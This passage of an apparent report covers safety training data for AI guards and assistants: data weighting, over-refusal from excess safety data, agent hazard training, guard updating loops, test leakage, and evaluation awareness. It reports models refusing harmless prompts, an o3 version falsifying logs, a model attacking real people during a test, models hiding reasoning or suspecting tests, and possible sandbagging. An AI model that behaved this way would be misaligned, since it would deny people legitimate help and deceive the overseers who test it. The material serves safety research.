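As before, $q_k$ describes what source $k$ supplies, and $\tilde{y}$ is the recorded label or reply. The loss $\ell$ is large when the model $m$ gives $\tilde{y}$ a low probability, and the weight $w_k$ sets how much errors on source $k$ matter. If the developer pools and shuffles the examples, each weight equals the source's share of the pool, so the source cheapest to produce can have the most influence.

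Weights can also arise by accident. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained agents that operate a computer through its screen and treated each step of a run as a separate training example. A 40-step run therefore counted about 40 times as much as a one-step refusal. In later reinforcement learning, they prevented this by dividing the credit for each run by its number of steps.

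The weight given to each training example can greatly affect how harmful a model becomes. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) covers fine-tuning on data that includes harmful examples. In one test, simply mixing in safety data left the model with a harmfulness score of 11.2. Giving the harmful examples less weight cut the score to 1.2, while accuracy on the main task fell only from 93.7% to 93.3%.

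The harmful share of the whole mix is $\sum_k w_k h_k$, where $w_k$ is source $k$'s share of the mix and $h_k$ is the harmful share of that source. A guard trained on a larger share of harmful examples tends to give higher scores to everything, which the developer can correct after training. An assistant trained on a larger share of prompts that call for a refusal tends to refuse more readily, and because it has no such score to correct, the developer usually has to change the data and train again.

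The formula leaves out the order of training, which matters because later training can undo earlier training. *SafeSearch* (2025) notes that training for usefulness first and safety second can make a model safer but less useful, so it shuffles the two kinds of data together.

### Correcting scores for the base rate

Suppose a guard's scores are calibrated on training data that are half harmful, so that 99% of the items scoring 0.99 there really are harmful. In use, only one item in 10,000 is harmful. Bayes' rule converts the training score $s$ into a score $s'$ for real use:

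$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})},$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate in use and $\pi_{\text{train}}$ is the harmful share of the training data. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. The balanced training set contributes a factor of 1, and the real base rate contributes 1/9,999. The corrected odds are about 0.0099, so the item has about a 1% chance of being harmful. For an even chance, the original score would have to be 0.9999.

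The correction leaves the ranking of items unchanged, so it catches no more harm than moving the threshold would. It helps reviewers predict how many flagged items will be harmful, but only if the developer has a good estimate of the base rate. Markov and colleagues report self-harm in 0.09% of one sample of OpenAI's traffic and 0.04% of sampled user prompts. A score of 0.99 means an 8% chance of harm at the first rate and 4% at the second.

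The formula also assumes that harmful and harmless items look the same in training as in use, and that only their proportions differ. Hard negatives break this assumption because ordinary harmless messages are easier to recognise than they are and rarely score 0.99. A real message with that score is therefore more likely to be harmful than the formula implies. Labelling a few hundred high-scoring real messages is a good way to check this.

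A developer could instead weight the training examples to match the real base rate, but this would undo the balancing. In a balanced set of 20,000 examples, each harmful one would get a weight of 0.0002, and all 10,000 together would count as much as two ordinary examples.

### OpenAI's 2022 moderation system

Markov and colleagues used nearly every kind of source, and their experience shows how the value of each one changes as a project matures.

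The developers started with no labelled traffic and found little public data for some categories, such as self-harm. So they had GPT-3 write examples from templates with randomly chosen details. One template asked for a forum post by a teenager about a friend's self-harm, with the word "camera" in it and some spelling errors. These examples and public datasets were enough to train a first model and the first annotators.

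That first model could then help find rare cases in real traffic. In a controlled comparison, the researchers began with 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds of training. In each round the current model scored 500,000 real items, and annotators labelled about 2,000 of them. Choosing those items partly by the model's scores made self-harm about 20 times as common among them, and it improved the model more in every category than choosing purely at random.

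Synthetic examples became useful again for correcting models that relied on particular words or phrases. An early model confidently classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. Another classified "all immigrants" as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were. The researchers filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with groups of people, which made the sentence hateful, and with objects such as "black blanket", which did not. Neither the insult nor the word "black" was then enough to predict the label.

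The effect of each addition differed by category. These are areas under the precision-recall curve on real traffic:

| Category | 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic | Plus 60,000 labelled real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples helped most with hate, which the templates addressed, but were associated with a worse score for extremely graphic violence. The real examples helped in every category, although they made up only 27% of the final pool.

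The researchers also generated synthetic data twice the size of their labelled set. They assumed that each text matched its prompt, so they labelled a text "harmful" if they had asked for harmful text. Adding these poorly labelled examples made the model worse. Markov and colleagues warn that academic datasets can also make a model worse once a developer has enough well-labelled examples of its own, partly because those datasets use different definitions of harm.

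They also tried to make public data more useful by training the model to represent public and real texts in similar ways. With public data alone, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the training data included labelled real examples, it raised that score only from 0.621 to 0.632, and the hate score fell slightly. The technique is therefore mainly useful early on, before labelled real examples are available.

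### Too much safety data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones. Most of the safety examples paired a harmful request with a refusal. Between 500 and 1,000 were enough to make the models much less harmful, with no clear loss on general benchmarks. With 2,000, about 9% of the mix, the model gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 safe prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The general benchmarks didn't reveal this because they contain few questions that sound dangerous.

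More recent models have the same problem. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, had Llama 3 8B answer each of 5,000 disguised harmful prompts 64 times, then trained it on those that most often got a harmful answer. The targets were safe answers that the model itself had given. They also tried adding one harmless prompt in the style of a jailbreak for every harmful one:

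| Training data | Successful attacks | Refusals of jailbreak-like harmless prompts | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Hardest harmful prompts | 2.1% | 80–84% | 32.0% |
| The same, plus harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49–51% | 14.3% |
| Random harmful prompts, plus harmless look-alikes | 7.9% | 30–40% | 16.7% |

The look-alikes undid about half the damage, but the model still refused harmless prompts far more often than before training. Choosing the hardest attacks made the model safer than choosing attacks at random, though it also made the model refuse more of the look-alikes. The WildJailbreak model, trained with a similar ratio, refused only 1.6% of harmless requests that looked like disguised attacks, but its developers started from a different model and mixed in far more general data.

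Adding harmful examples also shrinks the share of everything else in the mix. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports this effect in a small Brazilian Portuguese model. The researchers greatly increased the number of refusal examples but kept the same 200 general examples, whose share fell from about 49% to 10.6%. The model then refused half of the harmless test prompts, nearly twice as many as before.

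They then ran a controlled test that varied only the amount of general data. As its share rose from 10% to 50%, needless refusals fell from 32.4% to 5.9%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. The final rise may be chance, since it is only two more refusals out of 34 prompts and the researchers trained one model per setting. The fall from 11 refusals to two is more convincing. The safety score was perfect up to 30% general data and slightly lower above that, but with 16 harmful prompts, each failure changes the score by about six points.

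The kind of harmless data also matters. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that a generic set of harmless instructions left models refusing far too much, while harmless examples built from the innocent parts of the harmful prompts gave a better balance. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested changes to the safety replies instead. Training on replies that gave only the reasons for refusing caused fewer false refusals than training on replies that stated a refusal, at every size tested from 256 to 2,048 examples.

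### Safety and ability in computer-use agents

Besides obeying and refusing, an agent needs to be able to avoid a hazard and still finish its task. If a fake website appears while it is booking a train ticket, it should usually leave the site and finish the booking. Kang and colleagues therefore combined three kinds of runs in one round of supervised fine-tuning: 2,199 ordinary tasks, 460 tasks in which the agent avoided a hazard and finished the job, and 81 in which it refused because the request was harmful or it could not complete the task safely.

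They measured ability on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, and safety on OS-BLIND, in which harmless-sounding instructions lead to harm in context. The starting model was Qwen3.5-9B:

| Training data | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
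| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Training on ordinary tasks alone barely improved safety. Most of the gain came from the 81 refusals, which made up 3% of the runs. Without them, the rate of avoided attacks falls from 66.3% to 13.0%. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model could already refuse, but its training as an agent had not taught it when to stop.

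The hazard runs seem to do almost nothing to help the agent avoid attacks, but OS-BLIND cannot distinguish an agent that avoids a trap and finishes the task from one that refuses or fails. The runs do help the agent complete ordinary tasks. When the researchers replaced them with more refusals, the agent avoided about as many attacks, but its completion rate on ordinary tasks was 6.5 percentage points lower.

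The final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded only task completion, so it could have erased the safe behaviour. It raised completion by 4.5 points and lowered attack avoidance by 2 points, so the safe behaviour remained. But the stage used 961 tasks and a low learning rate, and a much longer run could do more damage.

Reinforcement learning aimed at safety can make a model refuse more harmless requests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 501 billion parameters. The company trained one copy for ability and another for safety, then trained a final model to imitate both. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised the safety copy's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% but lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5% (all percentages here are relative). Much of this change disappeared in the final model, which refused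 4.4% fewer harmful requests than the safety copy and complied with 9.9% more harmless ones. Its refusals of harmful requests were about 3.5% higher than after supervised fine-tuning, and its compliance with harmless ones was about 1.6% lower.

### No ratio fits every system

No published ratio of safety data to other data is known to hold across systems. Developers have settled on very different mixes:

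| Source | Model | Mix |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Chat models, 7–13 billion parameters | 500–1,000 safety examples per 20,000 general ones (2–5%) |
| Menezes and colleagues | Chat model, 1.7 billion | 44% refusals, 8% helpful answers to harmless requests, 48% general data |
| Kang and colleagues | Computer-use agent, 9 billion | 3% refusals, 17% hazards, 80% ordinary tasks |
| Reflection AI | Chat model and agent, 501 billion | For the safety copy, 1.6% safety data in fine-tuning and 5% in reinforcement learning |

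The percentages are partly misleading because they refer to different totals. Menezes and colleagues' model had already been trained on 291,223 general examples. If those are included, refusals fall from 44% of the data to about 0.5%. Reflection AI used five harmful tasks for every harmless one in its safety reinforcement learning, but the harmful tasks made up only about 4% of the full reinforcement learning mix. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) settled on 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples against over-refusal, after testing several sizes in one setup.

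The same data can also affect two models differently. When Reflection AI increased an early safety model from 100 to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or method, needless refusals fell by 48.7%, while performance on harmful requests worsened by 3.1%.

Adding safety data does not always make a model safer. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found the expected trade-off, in which more general data protected a model's abilities but reduced the safety gain. In *DataRx* (2026), however, increasing the share of safety examples from BeaverTails made models less safe, possibly because of poor labels. A few examples from the Aegis dataset helped a lot, but adding more sometimes increased successful attacks. A developer therefore has to try several mixes on its own model and measure both missed harm and needless refusals.

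### Sangfor's updating loop

The security company Sangfor changes its training mix whenever its guard misses a new kind of threat. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, SESG, which has been the main way Sangfor updates the guard since April 2026. The guard has 1.7 billion parameters, and its first version was trained on about 200,000 Chinese and English examples.

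Each round begins with a failure. Sangfor's security staff learn of new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and forums. New kinds of harmful content are harder to notice because the wording is ordinary. Customers report most of these, but SESG also searches live traffic using a novelty score:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x' \in N_k(x)} \left(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\right).$$

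Here $\phi$ converts a conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and $N_k(x)$ contains the $k = 10$ training examples most similar to $x$. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a high score means the conversation is unlike anything in the training data.

SESG keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training examples' scores. Even if live traffic looked exactly like the training data, this would pick out about 10,000 conversations in every million. SESG therefore groups similar conversations and sends a group to staff only if it has at least 30 members. Staff decide whether the group represents a new harm, a harmless change in use or noise. If they confirm a new harm, they write a description of what counts as harmful and attach at least 30 examples.

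Language models then generate about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a jailbreak technique such as rewriting requests in classical Chinese, they work out the rules of the technique and apply them to harmful and harmless plain requests. For a new subject such as gambling, they write both harmful and harmless requests about it. Further checks remove malformed and mislabelled examples.

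Next, SESG rebalances the batch towards the current guard's errors. The guard judges each example eight times, and an example is "hard" if any judgment is wrong or the average confidence is 0.8 or less. SESG keeps every hard example and adds some easy ones. It adds at most half as many easy examples as hard ones for the class the guard handles better, harmful or harmless, and at most a quarter as many for the other class.

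The first guard caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests, but it wrongly blocked 67% of harmless role-play prompts. The published totals imply that the rebalanced gambling batch was about 69% harmful and the role-play batch about 38%, so the harmful share varied widely between threats even within one system.

Ming and colleagues tested this step on both threats:

| New examples used | Gambling: number | Gambling: F1 | Role-play: number | Role-play: F1 |
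|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 97.3 | 4,000 | 98.5 |
| Hard only | 2,080 | 90.1 | 1,674 | 89.4 |
| Rebalanced, with the two rates swapped | 2,980 | 94.0 | 2,368 | 97.3 |
| Rebalanced | 2,740 | 98.6 | 2,235 | 98.4 |

Training only on hard examples made the guard clearly worse, probably because it also needs training on examples it already gets right. But rebalancing did little better than keeping all the examples, so its main benefit is a smaller training set. The comparison also didn't include a random subset of the same size, which might have done nearly as well.

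SESG then trains a new guard from the original base model on all the data it has kept from this and earlier rounds. If F1 on the new threat is below 90, SESG generates new data. If F1 is at least 95 and no earlier threat has lost more than five points, SESG deploys the new guard. Otherwise it adds a stage of reinforcement learning that penalises misses more than false alarms. Two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues studied needed this stage, which raised F1 from 92.7 to 96.7 in one and from 93.5 to 98.4 in the other. If a second attempt fails, people take over.

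A round takes about 16 hours: two for staff to confirm and describe the threat, five for generation, three for checking and six for training. Reinforcement learning adds about eight hours. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. Neither figure includes the time before anyone notices the threat, which could be much longer.

Between April and June, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, where the generating models were also weak. F1 scores on the six threats ranged from 22 to 84 at the start and from 96 to 99 after six rounds. The final guard also scored 92 to 97 on attacks that the researchers reproduced from published work, so it had learned more than the style of Sangfor's traffic.

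Some comparisons with other guards are less informative because Sangfor's definitions of harm follow the content rules where it operates. For example, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.9 out of 100 on one of the new categories, misinformation about which country a territory belongs to, but the low score may partly reflect different rules.

The updates did little damage to earlier abilities. F1 on classical Chinese jailbreaks was 96.7 after the first round and 96.2 after the sixth. The final guard scored slightly higher than the first on five of six general benchmarks. On the other, the public test set from Markov and colleagues, it scored 0.2 points lower. The score on that set had temporarily fallen by about three points in the fourth round.

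### How an updating loop can go wrong

A loop can learn only from failures that somebody or something detects. Ming and colleagues compared SESG with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains when a detector finds unusual input. The detector did not flag misinformation about territory or physical dangers as unusual, so AdaptiveGuard never adapted to either.

SESG's search has gaps too. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a million, too few to form a group of 30. Once SESG has trained on a category, similar conversations stop looking new, so a variant that the guard still misses may no longer stand out. Customers can report some of these failures, but they are more likely to report the ones that affect their own business.

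Forgetting is another risk, especially if a developer keeps training the same model on only the newest threats. Retraining on all the old data largely prevents this, but takes more computation each round. SESG's test could still miss a slow decline because it compares each new guard only with the previous one. An old threat's F1 could fall from 97 to 92, then 87, then 82 without breaking the five-point limit. Comparing each guard's score with the best earlier score would catch this.

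A system that learns from live traffic can take in misleading data that someone planted there, which is one reason Sangfor still requires people to confirm each threat.

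## Choosing test data

A developer who has settled on a training mix needs test data to find out whether it worked. The sources mislead in testing much as they do in training, so the right data depend on what the developer wants to claim:

| Claim | Data that can support it | Data that look suitable but are not |
|---|---|---|
| The system fails about this often in real use | A random sample of natural traffic, or replays of it | Red-team cases or difficult prompts, which over-represent failures |
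| Attackers will find it hard to break | New attacks from people or programs that can adapt to this system | Published jailbreaks, which the developer may have trained against |
| It can tell a permitted action from a similar forbidden one | Counterfactual pairs | A mixture of bomb recipes and questions about the weather |
| It will cope with unfamiliar material | A source, generator or time period left out of training | A random split of the training data |

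Counterfactual pairs are most informative when the developer scores each pair as a unit. A guard that blocks everything judges half the records correctly but gets no pair right. Random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right.

### Qwen3Guard's fall from 91% to 34%

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new prompts was 33.8%.

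Some of the gaps in this study are due to the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything loses accuracy on the new set even if it is equally good at spotting harm in both. The published totals make it possible to separate out the harmful prompts, except that they do not show how each guard judged the ten harmless new ones. That leaves a small range for each figure:

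| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

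Llama Guard's 26-point fall in accuracy disappears, because it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. Qwen3Guard's fall remains, and chance cannot explain it either, because the margin of error with 145 prompts is about 8 percentage points, far less than the 57-point gap.

Qwen3Guard's training data may have included the test prompts or close variants of them, which is called leakage. The guard may also have overfitted, learning the style of public attacks without having seen these particular ones. Both explanations fit the pattern that the guards with the best public scores had the largest drops. But guards evidently don't learn to catch every attack that is public, since the ten guards together missed about 46% of the jailbreaks in the public set that had been online since 2022 or 2023.

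The new prompts may also be harder. More than half present the request as research or ordinary business, without openly harmful words. Some may be harmful only under Young's definition. In one, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. That could be the start of fraud, but a real vendor might ask the same thing, and many guards' policies would allow it. The guards gave the wrong answer on 97% of the business prompts, which could mean they share a weakness or their policies differ from the labels. The annotators' close agreement with each other does not show that the guards' developers would agree with them.

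Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove contamination and that its test prompts, which were written for the study, may have favoured attacks expected to succeed. A follow-up could test new requests written in the blunt public style, as well as the public requests placed in a business setting. If Qwen3Guard caught the new blunt requests as often as the published ones, contamination would be an unlikely explanation. For now, the result is good evidence that a high score on public prompts does not carry over to requests like Young's, but weak evidence about why.

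Young recommends choosing guards mainly by how well they generalise, and picks out Granite Guardian 3.2 5B for its small generalisation gap. The gap alone is a poor measure, because a guard that catches no harmful prompts has no gap on them. The score on new prompts is more useful, and the two Granite models' scores on these are too close to separate them.

### Leakage without copies

Removing exact duplicates from the training data does not prevent leakage. Suppose a developer writes 25 versions of each of 100 harmful requests, then puts a random 80% of them in training and 20% in the test. Each test prompt will almost certainly have another version in training, because the chance that all 24 others land in the test is about $0.2^{24}$. The test therefore measures whether the guard recognises new wordings of requests it has already seen. The developer should split the 100 original requests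 first and write the variations afterwards.

Using the same generator for training and test data causes a similar problem, even when the requests are unrelated, because the guard can learn the generator's style. BARRED's guard seems to have done this.

If the same language model labels both the training and the test data, a guard can get credit for copying that model's mistakes. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong. A guard that reproduces the model's judgements exactly scores 100%, while a guard that is always right scores 95%.

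Leakage can also come from the developer's own decisions. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a guard, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them all on the same 200 items. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 85% on average, by luck. In practice the versions tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but it grows with each round of tuning. A second test set that the developer uses only once, after choosing the final version, gives a fair score.

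OpenAI points out that developers turn the misbehaviour they catch in deployed models into tests, then improve their models on those tests. Misbehaviour that monitors miss never becomes a test, so repeated tuning could favour models that misbehave only where it goes undetected.

### Leaving out a whole source

In a leave-one-source-out test, the developer trains on all the sources except one, tests on the missing one, and repeats this until every source has had a turn. With $K$ sources, the average score is

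$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A(m_{-k}, D_k),$$

where $D_k$ is the data from source $k$, $m_{-k}$ is the model trained without it, and $A$ is accuracy. A random split would let the model learn each source's habits from the training portion, such as a standard opening or a favourite kind of attack.

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) used this method with 13 public datasets to study how to check guards on traffic that privacy rules forbid people to read. A separate model takes an input and the guard's verdict, and predicts whether the verdict is right. Because this model is trained on labelled public data, the researchers needed to know how well it would do on data unlike its training data.

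The simplest alternative is to trust every verdict, which is right exactly as often as the guard is. The best results came from giving GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples from the other 12 datasets:

| Guard | Trusting every verdict | Best GPT-5.4 checker | Datasets where that checker did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
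| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

For Qwen3Guard, the checker raised average accuracy by 11 points, but it did better than simply trusting Qwen3Guard on fewer than half of the datasets. A developer who saw only the average might expect the checker to help on a new kind of traffic, though the odds are closer to even. A cheaper checker, made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, was on average slightly less accurate than simply trusting Qwen3Guard.

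Qwen3Guard averaged 68% on these 13 datasets, all of which are public, but scored 91% on Young's public prompts. Four of the 13 datasets test for instructions hidden in outside material, which a guard built to spot harmful requests may not handle well. The kind of threat a dataset covers seems to matter more here than whether the dataset is public.

The checkers that report a probability could rank verdicts usefully, but the probabilities were unreliable on unfamiliar datasets. Even in the best case, they differed from actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. At a setting where 15% of accepted verdicts were wrong, the best checkers could accept between 37.5% and 52% of a guard's verdicts. They could therefore help decide which verdicts need a second look, but, as Faulkner and colleagues conclude, they cannot provide a trustworthy accuracy figure for unlabelled traffic.

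Leaving out one dataset can still leave related data available. The 13 datasets include both BIPIA and BIPIA-code, which are probably related, so when one was left out, the other remained. GPT-5.4 may also have read some of these public datasets in its original training, which the rotation does not control for. Holding back data from a time period helps with this if the test material is newer than everything in the underlying model's training data. A strict test would combine both methods by using a new source that appeared after the model.

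### A silent trial on live traffic

Before replacing a guard, a developer can run the new one on live traffic without acting on its outputs while the old one stays in use, as Anthropic did with its newer weapons guard. The test prompts are representative because they are the live traffic itself.

A silent trial is especially good for comparing two guards, since reviewers need to read only the exchanges on which the guards disagree. Suppose that, in a million exchanges, the old guard flags 1,000 and the new one flags 800, with 600 flagged by both. Reviewers find 40 harmful exchanges among the 400 that only the old guard flagged, and 60 among the 200 that only the new guard flagged. The new guard therefore catches 20 more harmful exchanges and raises 220 fewer false alarms. Harmful exchanges that both guards miss do not change this difference, but the developer would need to sample unflagged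 traffic to estimate either guard's recall.

A silent trial, in which the guard blocks nothing, can show how much traffic the guard would interrupt but not how attackers and agents would respond. A blocked attacker might try ten other prompts, and an agent stopped at one step might find a safe way to finish or abandon a legitimate task. Measuring resistance to attack and the effect on useful work therefore requires a guard that can block. Reviewers also need permission to read the exchanges, which zero-retention customers do not give.

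### WildChat and Petri

Sheahan and Carroll's ranking of models on WildChat conversations was almost the same as the ranking from Petri, Anthropic's audit tool, which stages long conversations to bring out failures such as deception and undermining oversight. The rankings were this close even though ordinary traffic and staged dangers should test different things. Among the 11 models in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 means an identical order, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order. If there were no ties, one model moved two places and two others moved one place each.

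One reading is that models have a general trait of safety, so a model that handles everyday requests well also tends to act safely in a crisis that gives it a reason to do harm. If so, public conversations, which are easy to collect, would provide some evidence about how a model behaves in dangerous situations that almost never occur in them.

The other reading is that common failures dominate Petri's overall score. In a staged conversation about sabotage, a model can also invent facts, follow instructions too readily or hide its uncertainty. If those failures account for most of the differences between models, both tests measure ordinary quality, and Petri's ranking provides little information about sabotage. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which reading is right.

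The agreement could also come from general progress. If newer models do better on almost everything, any two reasonable tests will put old models near the bottom and new ones near the top. The researchers also had to infer some model names in the Petri results from release dates, so some pairings could be wrong.

A direct test would be to rank the models again using only Petri's most serious failures. If the ranking still agreed with WildChat's among models released at about the same time, the case for a general trait would be much more convincing. Agreement was weaker for single kinds of failure. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models separately on each of 18 categories, the WildChat rankings had an average correlation of only 0.57 with those from real use. Five similar models are harder to rank than 11 from several companies, which may explain part of the difference. Still,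 a developer worried about one danger should test for it and not rely on an overall ranking.

### When the model suspects a test

Staged tests are becoming harder to interpret because models often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) AISI's finding that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

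Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it measures something narrower. In automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. The figure is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. The share was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The result also matters for the public model Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

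Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a staged test. Normally this would put its rate of misbehaviour in such scenarios below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs, only 40 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and 40 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. Even that bound assumes the 40 runs are typical, and they may be the least dramatic scenarios, where any model would behave well.

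More runs would help only if the model did not suspect a test in enough of them, and researchers cannot always tell when it did. Anthropic said that the earlier Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness of tests into words. Models can also now do more thinking without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For the best earlier models, the figure was about 6 minutes. A low rate of written suspicion is therefore weaker evidence than it was a year ago that models did not suspect a test.

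One of OpenAI's tests shows how hard it can be to interpret an apparent improvement. In a scenario that tempts a model to falsify a log, an intermediate version of o3 did so in 95.2% of runs, and its reasoning mentioned grading or oversight in 54.9%. By release, these rates had fallen to 0.7% and 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

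Bad behaviour in a staged test is still informative. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

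Staged tests can still help compare models, even when the models suspect they are being tested. In the OpenAI study where models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. However, OpenAI's experiments suggest that what a model thinks the test is measuring helps explain the gap, so a test could still misrank two models that guess differently.

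The obvious remedy is to make scenarios more realistic, and AISI has built a tool on top of Petri that imitates real deployment. Replays of real chats raised very little suspicion in GPT-5.2, though replays of agent runs raised more in later models. Realism has to improve with every generation, because newer models are better at spotting inconsistent tool results and obstacles that look planted. In its latest risk report, as Kumari describes it in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. It also warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, in which case a low score would not show that the ability is missing.
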